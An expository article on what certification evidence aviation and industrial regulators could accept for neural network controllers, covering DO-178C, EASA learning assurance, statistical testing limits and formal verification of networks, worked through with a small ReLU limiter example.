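# Certification evidence for safety-critical neural network controllers

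## What certification asks of control software, and how a neural controller differs

Certification is the procedure in which a public authority judges a manufacturer's evidence and decides whether a product that could kill people, such as an airliner, may enter service. For control software, the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces or a plant's valves, that evidence has developed on the assumption that somebody writes down what the program must do, somebody writes code that does it, and somebody else checks the code against the description.

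A neural network fits this picture badly because nobody writes it by hand. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer usually adjusts repeatedly until the outputs match a collection of examples. Engineers still want to use neural networks as controllers because they can learn a control law from data when a physical model is missing or too slow to compute with. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists examples from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, including a network that imitates an optimising controller for a cooling tower and another that steers a particle beam.

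A *neural controller* is a neural network that stays fixed after development and whose outputs command a physical system or advise its operator. Aviation is the best place to start in working out what evidence would let an authority accept one, because its rules are the most detailed about what a developer has to show.

### From a failure to an assurance level

The manufacturer of a transport airplane begins with a safety assessment, examining what happens when each function of the airplane fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standardised the criteria for these assessments, including those for flight controls, in its August 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into five severities. Each severity corresponds to a *design assurance level*, which sets how much evidence the software needs.

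| Level | Severity of the failure | What the failure does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane |
| B | Hazardous | Cuts safety margins by a large amount, overloads the crew, or seriously injures or kills a few people |
| C | Major | Cuts safety margins significantly, or adds significantly to the crew's workload |
| D | Minor | Cuts safety margins slightly, or adds a little routine work |
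| E | No safety effect | At most inconveniences people |

For a pump or a cable, engineers can estimate how often the part will fail. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to happen during the operating life of all airplanes of the type. No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however unlikely the failure.

This kind of arithmetic does not suit software, because software does not wear out. A mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes harm whenever an input triggers it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide for NASA, that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. Authorities therefore ask for *development assurance*, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic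 work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This evidence is mostly about how the software was developed, which is where a neural network differs from other software.

### The DO-178C chain

DO-178C turns development assurance into concrete tasks. The US standards body RTCA issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it as ED-12C. A developer does not have to use it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA lists as active, recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A developer who does use it must meet every objective for the assigned level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has harmonised its own text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance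 Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, with the FAA's as far as practicable.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the chain of documents at the centre of DO-178C. A very small piece of flight software shows how the chain works. Suppose an actuator can follow only commands between −1 and 1 on some scale.

1. The system requirement: the command to the actuator must stay within the range that the actuator can follow.
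2. The high-level requirement, for the software as a whole: the software shall limit the demand z to the range −1 to 1.
3. The low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly: the function returns −1 if z is below −1, returns 1 if z is above 1, and otherwise returns z.
4. The source code: two comparisons and three assignments.
5. The executable object code, which a compiler produces from the source and which the aircraft's computer runs.

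Tracing must connect every requirement to something that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement that explains why it exists. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is called *extraneous code*, and the developer has to find and deal with it.

Human reviewers compare adjacent levels of the development chain. They check that the lower level complies with the upper one and that each requirement is accurate, consistent with the others, suited to the target computer and verifiable. Tracing shows that a link between the levels exists, while reviewers judge whether that link is correct.

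Testers run the object code against both the high-level and low-level requirements. They use inputs within the normal range, and abnormal ones to see whether the program still behaves acceptably. Hayhurst and colleagues, writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, report that levels A to D need tests for every high-level requirement, and levels A to C also need them for every low-level requirement.

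Finally, the developer uses structural coverage to check the tests, by running the requirements-based tests and measuring how much of the code they exercise. Unexercised code can mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. The tests need to be written from the requirements first. Tests written from the code could reach every line without revealing that the team forgot to implement a requirement, because there would be no code for that requirement.

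Moy and Ledinot, who worked for a tool vendor and an aircraft maker, reported in 2013 that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no death had been traced to software that failed to implement its requirements. That is a good record, but it excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement. It is also expensive to achieve, as projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work.

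### Three measures of coverage

The measures cover the program's logic at different levels of detail. For example, this line accompanies the limiter and warns the pilot when the demand is out of range: *if z < −1 or z > 1, switch on the warning*. The whole expression between "if" and the comma is a *decision*, and each of the two comparisons is a *condition*.

*Statement coverage* means the tests have run every statement at least once. The single test z = −2 achieves it here. *Decision coverage* means every decision has come out both true and false, so the tester adds z = 0. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had left the second comparison out of the line.

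*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, closes that gap. The tests must make every condition both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay fixed. Adding a test with z = 2 is enough. Only the first comparison changes between z = 0 and z = −2, only the second changes between z = 0 and z = 2, and the warning changes in both cases. DO-178C keeps the requirements that Hayhurst and colleagues describe: statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC for level A only.

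Testing every combination of conditions is impractical for large decisions. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, whereas modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) usually needs about n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in five Level A units from real airplanes. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take nearly 22 years.

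### What DO-333 and DO-330 allow

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a developer replace some of the testing with proof. It defines a formal method as a model with an exact mathematical meaning, combined with an analysis of that model. The analysis may be theorem proving, exhaustive exploration of states (model checking), or a calculation with safe over-estimates of what the program can do (abstract interpretation). A proof covers every input that its assumptions admit, so counting the lines exercised by tests no longer makes sense. Moy and Ledinot describe four substitutes: the developer shows that the proof covers each requirement and justifies its assumptions; that the requirements fix an output for every input condition; that data flow only where the design intends; and that no extraneous code remains, which a person has to check by review. The second substitute is limited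 because no formal method can detect every missing requirement, and this limit matters a good deal for neural networks. The FAA accepts DO-333, like the other supplements, only together with DO-178C itself.

Airbus did this before DO-333 existed, by special agreement with the authorities. Its *unit proof* replaced part of the unit testing for critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a C function as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs, another step produces the code, and a proof tool then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions for all inputs. Moy and Ledinot found that the method took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because repeating a proof after a change takes little work. Airbus still tested the integrated software, including its timing, because the high-level requirements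 were in ordinary language.

A team at the French manufacturer Dassault experimented with formal analysis on the flight control software of Falcon business jets. Abstract interpretation settled about 85 percent of the assertions, and theorem proving settled the rest. The work strengthened a manual analysis but did not replace tests.

A proof about source code may not hold for the running program if the compiler changes the program's behaviour or the proof ignores something the machine does. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how avionics developers combine several tools to prevent this. The proof tool Frama-C checks individual functions but assumes that no arithmetic overflows and all pointers are valid, which another analyser, Astrée, checks. The compiler CompCert, which has itself been mathematically proved correct, ensures that the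 results also hold for the binary, and further tools bound the running time and rounding errors. Urban and Miné regard this as the standard that neural network verification has to reach. This standard is demanding because every tool has to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it reports as proved must hold when the program runs.

DO-330 covers the tools themselves. A developer must *qualify* a tool, meaning supply evidence that it can be trusted, if the tool replaces or automates a task and nobody checks its output by other means. There are five tool qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool whose output becomes part of Level A software, because the tool could introduce an error into the airplane. A tool that can overlook an error but not introduce one needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if developers of Level A or B software also rely on it to skip other checks. According to Moy and Ledinot,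 few projects make the effort to qualify a compiler, and they examine and test its output instead. A neural controller raises the question of whether anyone can examine the output of the training software in the same way.

### A neural controller as a formula

The networks that matter most here are *feedforward*: numbers go in at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out at the other, with no loops. The basic operation is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). With x for the list of inputs and u for the command, a feedforward ReLU network with m layers is

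h₀ = x

hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, m − 1

u = Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ

Each Wᵢ is a table of weights and each bᵢ is a list of constants called *biases* (loosely, "the weights" means both). A layer multiplies its input by the weights, adds the biases, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU). The last layer omits the ReLU because a controller usually has to give negative commands too.

Each component of a hidden layer is a *neuron*. A neuron is on when its ReLU receives a positive number and off otherwise. The *activation pattern* is the set of neurons that are on for a given input. While the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output follows a straight line or a flat plane. The network is therefore *piecewise linear*, made of flat pieces joined at the edges.

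A network with two neurons is enough to show this, and it will serve as the example controller throughout:

u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

Its behaviour can be worked out by hand.

- If z is at most −1, both neurons are off, and u = 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.
- If z lies between −1 and 1, only the first neuron is on, and u = (z + 1) − 0 − 1 = z.
- If z is at least 1, the second neuron contributes z − 1, and u = (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1.

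The fourth pattern, with the second neuron on and the first off, never occurs, because z − 1 cannot be positive when z + 1 is not. So the network computes the same function as the program "limit z to between −1 and 1" for every real number z. It meets the low-level requirement of the limiter above exactly, although no programmer wrote a comparison or branch in it.

### Three origins of the same network

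The seven numbers in the example controller could have come about in three ways, and the evidence available to a certification authority depends on which one is true.

Most commonly, the network is trained from data. The developer collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the errors small. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, covers only networks that are trained this way and do not keep learning in service.

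A *compiled network* gets its weights by translating a program, without using data. The limiter is easy to translate by hand, and every number in the resulting network can be traced to the program. For z below −1, the program's output is −1, which gives the final constant. At z = −1 the slope rises from 0 to 1, so the translator adds a neuron that switches on there, with output weight +1. At z = 1 the slope falls back to 0, so the translator adds a second neuron that switches on there, with output weight −1.

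The remaining possibility is for developers to design or train a network, without starting from a program, so that people can read it as one afterwards. Someone given only the formula for the example controller could recover the three cases, as the calculation above does, and review them like ordinary code. That takes a minute with two neurons, but the developer of a network of useful size has to plan for it to be readable.

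### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose the limiter is a trained neural network. The system requirement and the high-level requirement stay the same. The program that runs the network is conventional software, a few loops that multiply and add, so a developer can write, review and test it in the ordinary way. The difficulty is with the low-level requirement, which comes between the high-level requirement and the code.

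Training might well produce this network:

u = 0.5·ReLU(2z + 2) − 4·ReLU(0.25z − 0.25) − 1

Doubling the input to a ReLU and halving its output doesn't change the function the network computes. A single weight, such as 0.25, doesn't implement any requirement. Infinitely many other sets of weights would have worked equally well, and the training algorithm stopped at this one because of its starting point and the order of the examples.

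Ordinary code also involves arbitrary choices. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that a requirement to double y may become 2 × y, y + y or y / 0.5, depending on who writes it. A reviewer can still quickly check y / 0.5 against its requirement without looking at the rest of the program, but can't do the same for a single trained weight, because it has no meaning apart from all the others.

If the developer declared the weights themselves to be the low-level requirement, the code would trace perfectly to it, but the traceability gap would move up one level. A reviewer would have to confirm that several thousand numbers comply with a requirement written in English. Filing the weights as configuration data, under DO-178C's *parameter data item* category, raises much the same problem. Flight software already contains many constants of this kind, but an engineer can normally produce the calculation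 behind a conventional control gain.

The consequences go beyond paperwork. Suppose that the examples ran from z = −3 to z = 3, and that training got one weight of the example controller slightly wrong:

u = ReLU(z + 1) − 0.99·ReLU(z − 1) − 1

For z above 1 this gives 0.99 + 0.01z. At z = 3, the edge of the data, the output is 1.02, an error of 2 percent that a tolerance in the tests might well allow. At z = 101 the output is 2, twice the permitted limit, and it keeps growing with z. A coverage report would not reveal this behaviour, because the tests z = −2, 0 and 2 run every line of the code and produce every activation pattern the network has. In a conventional program, unintended behaviour might show up as a line that no test had reached.

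How much this matters depends on the assurance level. A network whose failure has only minor effects may avoid most of the difficulty, because Level D requires no tests against low-level requirements, but networks at Level C and above face it in full. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a committee of SAE International, a standards body for vehicles and aircraft, reviewed the current aerospace standards to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for such systems. Other industries have the same gap. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, does not consider neural networks in safety functions.

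There are five main positions on how to fill this gap in the evidence. EASA's approach, *learning assurance*, seeks the evidence in the data and the training, where the developer must show that the team has found and corrected the errors. Researchers in formal verification would leave the weights unexplained and prove the important properties of the finished network, either by itself or together with the aircraft or plant it controls. Others would compile the network from a program, so that every weight can again be traced to a requirement. Others would build networks that an engineer can read and review as programs. The most conservative proposal is to rely little on the network and surround it with a conventional safety monitor, which takes over when the network's command would be dangerous.

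These positions differ on whether anybody can write requirements complete enough to judge a network against, whether evidence that assumes exact real arithmetic still holds on a computer that rounds, and whether a developer can put firm bounds on the network's running time and on how a hardware fault can affect it.

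## The case for evidence about data and training

The regulators' case starts from the premise that the usual "flow-down of requirements" may not fully describe how a system that learns from data behaves, which EASA (2026) accepts in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the joint committee writing the industry standard, similarly states that a machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace this design directly to what the aircraft needs.

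Neither body concludes that trained networks cannot be assured. People still choose the examples, the learning algorithm and the conditions of use, and a developer can plan, review and correct those choices like any other engineering work. EASA calls this *learning assurance*, a term it introduced in its first AI roadmap in 2020. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that training on samples would "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". Reviewers therefore ask whether the examples match the conditions of service, whether the network works on data outside those examples, and whether the aircraft's computer runs the network that the team tested. They no longer ask whether each weight follows from a requirement.

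### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs back up through the tests at each level. In a joint report, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds neural networks for aircraft, turned the V into a W. The first V goes from requirements, through data and training, to a network that works on the developer's computers. The second goes from that network to a verified program on the aircraft's computer. EASA regards the report as its first major step in defining learning assurance.

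The developer begins with the requirements and the *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a camera system, this might cover runway types, weather, distance and the angle of the sun. For the limiter, it could be a single range of z. The slightly wrong limiter u = ReLU(z + 1) − 0.99·ReLU(z − 1) − 1 is close to correct up to z = 3, where its examples end, and its error grows beyond that. If the developer declares a domain from −3 to 3, the large errors lie outside it, and the aircraft needs a way to detect when z leaves the domain. If the developer declares −200 to 200, the next step should expose the problem, because no example lies beyond 3.

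The next step is data management, in which the developer divides the data into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set, for comparing candidate networks, and a test set, held back for the final evaluation. The evidence has to show that the labels are correct, that the data are *complete* (they cover every part of the domain) and that they are *representative* (conditions appear about as often as they will in service). Completeness and representativeness can conflict. The training set should include many examples of a crosswind that occurs once in ten thousand landings, so that the network can learn it, but a test set full of such landings would give a biased estimate of the failure rate in service.

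One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. This is easy with one input, as in the limiter, but ten inputs with ten intervals each produce ten billion cells. Most of them will stay empty however long the team collects data, so someone has to judge which combinations matter. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that EASA builds learning assurance on the operational design domain and specifies some of its properties, but gives developers no format or method for defining it.

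Evidence about training consists mostly of records of the network's structure, the learning algorithm, the settings and the software versions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers ran their training software in a deterministic mode, which helps them reproduce results. They also trained the network on every runway where it would be used, an approach they call healthy overfitting. The network then has to generalise only to new weather, light and views, but adding a runway requires new training and new evidence.

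The developer now has to verify what the network has learned, beginning with *generalisation*, its performance on cases it has not seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple bound. With n test cases, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the network fails on 50 of 10,000 test cases, the measured failure rate is 0.5 percent, and the true rate is below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). This bound holds only if the developer drew the test cases independently from the conditions the network will face in service and never used them to choose the network.

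*Stability* has two meanings here. A training procedure is stable if leaving out or changing a few examples hardly alters the resulting network. The developer can check this by retraining. A trained network is stable if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. The example controller has no slope greater than 1, so sensor noise of 0.01 moves its command by at most 0.01. *Robustness* covers harsher conditions, such as a failed sensor, an input at the edge of the domain, or a deliberately altered image.

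The second V starts from the ML Model Description, an unambiguous specification of the trained network. Programmers build the embedded version from this specification, and the developer must show that it behaves like the verified network, within a justified error. The team then tests the embedded version on the target computer, checks the data and learning records again, and verifies the whole *machine learning constituent* against its requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE use this term for the models and the data processing they need, treated as one unit so that existing standards can still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

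A team that works this way should catch many mistakes, such as wrong labels, test images that leaked into the training set, or a winter missing from the recordings. But its final evidence is still measured performance, which does not establish how the network behaves on every input. The committee's presentation is slightly inconsistent on this point. It describes a deployed network as software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither, but a few lines later it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under DO-178C, a developer who finds an error in the software has to deal with it, whereas a performance threshold allows errors up to a certain rate, which someone has to measure.

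### Which systems the rules cover

EASA has made learning assurance binding only in individual projects. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), known as SC-AI-01, is a *special condition*, an extra requirement for a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. It applies to the certification specifications for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning. EASA named a narrow legal gap, the lack of adequate provisions on explainability and ethics in the existing specifications.

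Outside such projects, the Concept Paper is guidance. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and stated that it was not yet ["definitive or detailed guidance"]. The agency classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems may act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. Issue 02 covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and error from a reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge).

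EASA is preparing formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, will apply the general specifications to each part of aviation.

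The industry standard, ED-324, which SAE will issue as ARP6983, has been delayed. In August 2025 the SAE and EUROCAE committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA has no general rule for trained networks and works through individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours small steps and separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The FAA has also examined the W-shaped process in a joint study with Daedalean of a camera-based landing aid. One aim was to find out whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules, according to the company's statement in AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022). In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics'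 *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both authorities as still developing guidance.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it covers | Highest assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-AI-01 | Final since April 2022 | Machine learning that assists people, in small aeroplanes | C, through the guidance it applies |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | C |
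| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Comment period over | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | No higher limit announced |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses | AI that assists or cooperates with people | Rules for each domain still to come |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning, fixed after training | C |
| FAA | No general rule | Individual projects | Decided by project |

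Valot and colleagues (2025) read the EASA guidance and the ED-324 draft as stopping at Major and Minor failures, which means Levels C and D. The committee states that a developer whose safety assessment gives a level above C cannot use the standard, because the technology is new. Proposed Issue 03 covers more techniques and higher degrees of automation, but EASA did not announce an extension to higher criticality. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog on the opening chapters, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If that is right and the proposal survives the consultation, a Level B function might need only Level C evidence.

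For controllers, the restriction to supervised learning may matter as much as the restriction to Level C. Supervised learning needs a correct output for every example. A network that imitates an existing controller, such as CERN's cooling-tower network, can take those outputs from that controller, but a network that learns to fly by trial and error in a simulator has no such source. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a later issue of ED-324, and EUROCAE does not expect even the analysis of what is missing until June 2027.

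EASA notes in Issue 02 that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based AI, in which people write down the knowledge explicitly, because of aviation's high safety standards.

### The wait for a first approval

The candidate furthest along is Daedalean's traffic detector, which finds birds, gliders and other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. Daedalean is seeking Level C for both from the FAA and EASA at the same time.

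The expected date has moved at least twice. In 2022, Daedalean planned to have the certificate in 2023 and, in 2024, to upgrade its landing system to Level B, for direct control of the aircraft in an emergency landing. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 for the traffic detector. By June 2025, the two authorities had finished two of their four audits, and AIN (2025) expected approval by the end of that year. In January 2026, the defence and aerospace company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean and said the civil work would continue.

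As of October 2026, neither the company nor the authorities appear to have announced an approval. Certification delays are common, and the small company's change of owner may explain part of this delay. Still, nobody can yet cite an approved airborne network as proof that learning assurance works in practice, even for a device that only advises a pilot and backs up other equipment.

### Cars and industrial plant

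Other sectors have developed similar expectations through different processes. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which grades the required rigour by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the most strict. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI, including how to manage data sets and build a structured argument that the evidence is sufficient. The carmaker assembles that argument, and in much of the world no authority approves the software line by line before sale.

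Industrial plants fall under IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and sets a range of failure rates for each level. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is more permissive and divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for the first class and need additional methods for the second, while no known methods are enough for the third. TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide them. A trained network of useful size would normally belong in the second class at best, so plant engineers have to look for much the same evidence as aircraft makers.

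### A runway-sign classifier at Level C

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows most clearly what learning assurance looks like on a complete design, a deep neural network that finds and identifies airport signs in camera images. The assurance level such a system needs depends on its use. It could show the signs to pilots, or trigger a warning or the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without air traffic control's approval. In an aircraft that taxis by itself, the same output could require Level B or Level A.

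An earlier version had met the objectives for Level D, which has the least demanding requirements under the conventional rules. To reach Level C, the researchers combined evidence specific to machine learning, such as data management, with *architectural mitigation*, which means arranging the system so that an error in one component does not make the whole system fail. They used two dissimilar networks for the same task so that one could reveal the other's mistakes.

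Researchers argue that the design could be certified, but no authority has approved it. Their argument also has a gap where it most needs support. Two networks with different structures may still learn from pictures of the same airports, labelled by people who followed the same instructions. If neither training set contains a sign half covered in snow, both networks may misread that sign in the same way, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. To claim credit for the second network, the developer would have to show how often the two fail together. The design also goes only as far as Level C and does not extend to letting the network steer the aircraft.

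### Failures too rare to test for

If the evidence for a network is its measured performance, the measurements have to reach the failure rates that aviation demands. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that for the most critical functions they cannot. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that λ is below one in a billion, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5 percent when λ = 10⁻⁹:

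T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

The test would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers in parallel. A single failure would lengthen the test, and retraining the network would mean starting it again. A simulator can run faster than real time, but the claim then depends on the simulator accurately reproducing events that happen once in a billion hours.

The flight tests in the FAA's study with Daedalean consisted of eighteen approaches, some to runways that the network had not seen in training, and the company reported that the system performed well. Even if all eighteen had been independent and free of failures, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 15 percent per approach.

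Conventional software has the same problem, and authorities accept it at Level A although nobody measures its failure rate. They rely on the chain of requirements, reviews and traces, which a trained network lacks. The objection is also much weaker at lower levels. The FAA's figure for a Major failure is around one in 100,000 per hour, and demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet could collect. The committee gives novelty as its reason for stopping at Level C, but the number of hours required would justify a limit at about the same level.

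Regulators and developers reply that the network does not have to meet the aircraft's target alone. A safety assessment divides the target among the components, and can allow a higher failure probability for a component whose failures something else will catch. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the safety assessment assigned the runway detector Level C and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. About 30,000 failure-free approaches would demonstrate that at 95 percent confidence. Recorded flights could supply them if the approaches were independent of one another and of the training data.

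The architectural reply depends on multiplying the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If the network fails once in 10,000 approaches and an independent backup fails once in 100,000, both fail together once in a billion. But if fog causes most of the network's failures and also disturbs the backup, the backup might fail in one of every hundred cases in which the network does. Both would then fail together once in a million approaches, a thousand times more often. Butler and Finelli had already made this point about redundant programs. Engineers cannot simply assume that the programs fail independently, and measuring their independence at these rates takes as much testing as before. The architectural reply is sound when the backup works on a different principle from the network, but weak when both components learn from similar data, as the two sign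 classifiers do.

Two papers in 2026 returned to the idea of statistical certification. One of them, *Bounding the Black Box*, proposes it for AI and cites aviation as evidence that regulators can set verifiable thresholds for complex systems, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control. This precedent is weaker than it appears, because the FAA applies that figure to a failure of the aircraft's function, and developers who follow DO-178C do not demonstrate it for the software. Any statistical certificate also rests on assumptions that the network itself cannot guarantee: that the test inputs are independent and occur as often as they will in service, that the network stays the same, and that the tester recognises failures.

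*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) presents a way to reduce the number of tests needed. Its method divides a program's inputs into regions according to the path the program takes. Where the mathematics is tractable, it analyzes a region exactly using symbolic reasoning. It runs random samples only in the remaining regions, where it puts a confidence bound on the failure rate. It then weights each region by its probability.

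The flawed limiter is simple enough to analyze this way by hand, using its activation patterns as the regions. A command above 1.05 counts as a failure. For z up to 1, the output is exactly right, so those regions add nothing to the failure probability. For z above 1, the output is 0.99 + 0.01z, which exceeds 1.05 only when z is greater than 6. We can therefore tell without running the network that the failure probability is the probability that z exceeds 6.

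The answer now depends entirely on how often such demands occur. If z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds 6 slightly less than once in a billion demands. If the standard deviation is 1.2, it exceeds 6 about 290 times as often. A few hundred recorded demands would be enough to tell those two standard deviations apart, but they would give almost no evidence about whether the distribution remains normal as far out as 6, where the team may never have recorded a demand.

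## The case for proving properties of the network

To calculate the flawed limiter's failure probability, the team needed to know how often z exceeds 6, which they could hardly measure. They also needed to show that the command is acceptable for every z up to 6, which took only a few lines of algebra and no measurements.

Researchers in formal verification want to base the evidence for a neural controller on proofs about its outputs. Once training has ended, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and software can analyze it over a whole region of inputs at once. A proof covers every input in that region, whereas even a billion test inputs leave gaps between them. Because the proof concerns only the outputs, developers don't need to explain the weights. Airbus's unit proofs for ordinary C functions use the same approach, and DO-333 already lets developers claim certification credit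 for them.

### The verification problem

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, a study of two networks built by Boeing, define the problem precisely. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, decide whether

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Each set must consist of the points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. For the example controller, X could be −3 ≤ z ≤ 3 and Y could be −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. A statement of this form is a *property* of the network.

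Most tools instead look for a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If one exists, the query is *satisfiable* (SAT) and the property is false; otherwise, the query is *unsatisfiable* (UNSAT) and the property holds. Like any other formal method, a verifier has to be sound, but it does not have to be *complete*. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

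Suppose the developer of the flawed limiter declares a domain from −200 to 200 for z and asks for a proof that the command stays within 1.05. A complete verifier would return a counterexample such as z = 101, where the command is 2. This would reveal the error even if the developer had no examples beyond z = 3. If the declared domain ends at 3, the proof succeeds, but the aircraft still needs a way to detect when z leaves the domain.

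### From loose bounds to a proof

The cheapest method passes a range through the network instead of a single number. This is *interval arithmetic*. For the example controller, with z between −3 and 3, it works like this:

- z + 1 lies between −2 and 4, so the first ReLU returns something between 0 and 4.
- z − 1 lies between −4 and 2, so the second ReLU returns something between 0 and 2.
- u is the first minus the second minus 1, so it lies between 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 and 4 − 0 − 1 = 3.

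These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, since the true range is −1 to 1. For the output to be 3, the first neuron would have to return 4, which requires z = 3, while the second returned 0, which requires z to be at most 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same z. Urban and Miné describe this as the general trade-off of abstract interpretation, in which anything the analysis proves about its over-estimate is true of the real program, but the analysis can also raise false alarms.

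*Linear bound propagation* preserves some of the lost connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in z. Over this range, ReLU(z + 1) never rises above the line joining its two end points, which is (2/3)z + 2. ReLU(z − 1) never falls below the line s(z − 1), for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give

u ≤ (2/3)z + 2 − s(z − 1) − 1 = (2/3 − s)z + 1 + s

With s = 0 the bound is 3 again, but with s = 2/3 the z cancels and the bound falls to 5/3. The same argument gives a lower bound of −5/3. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes automatically and uses graphics processors to handle many neurons at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank it first among thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

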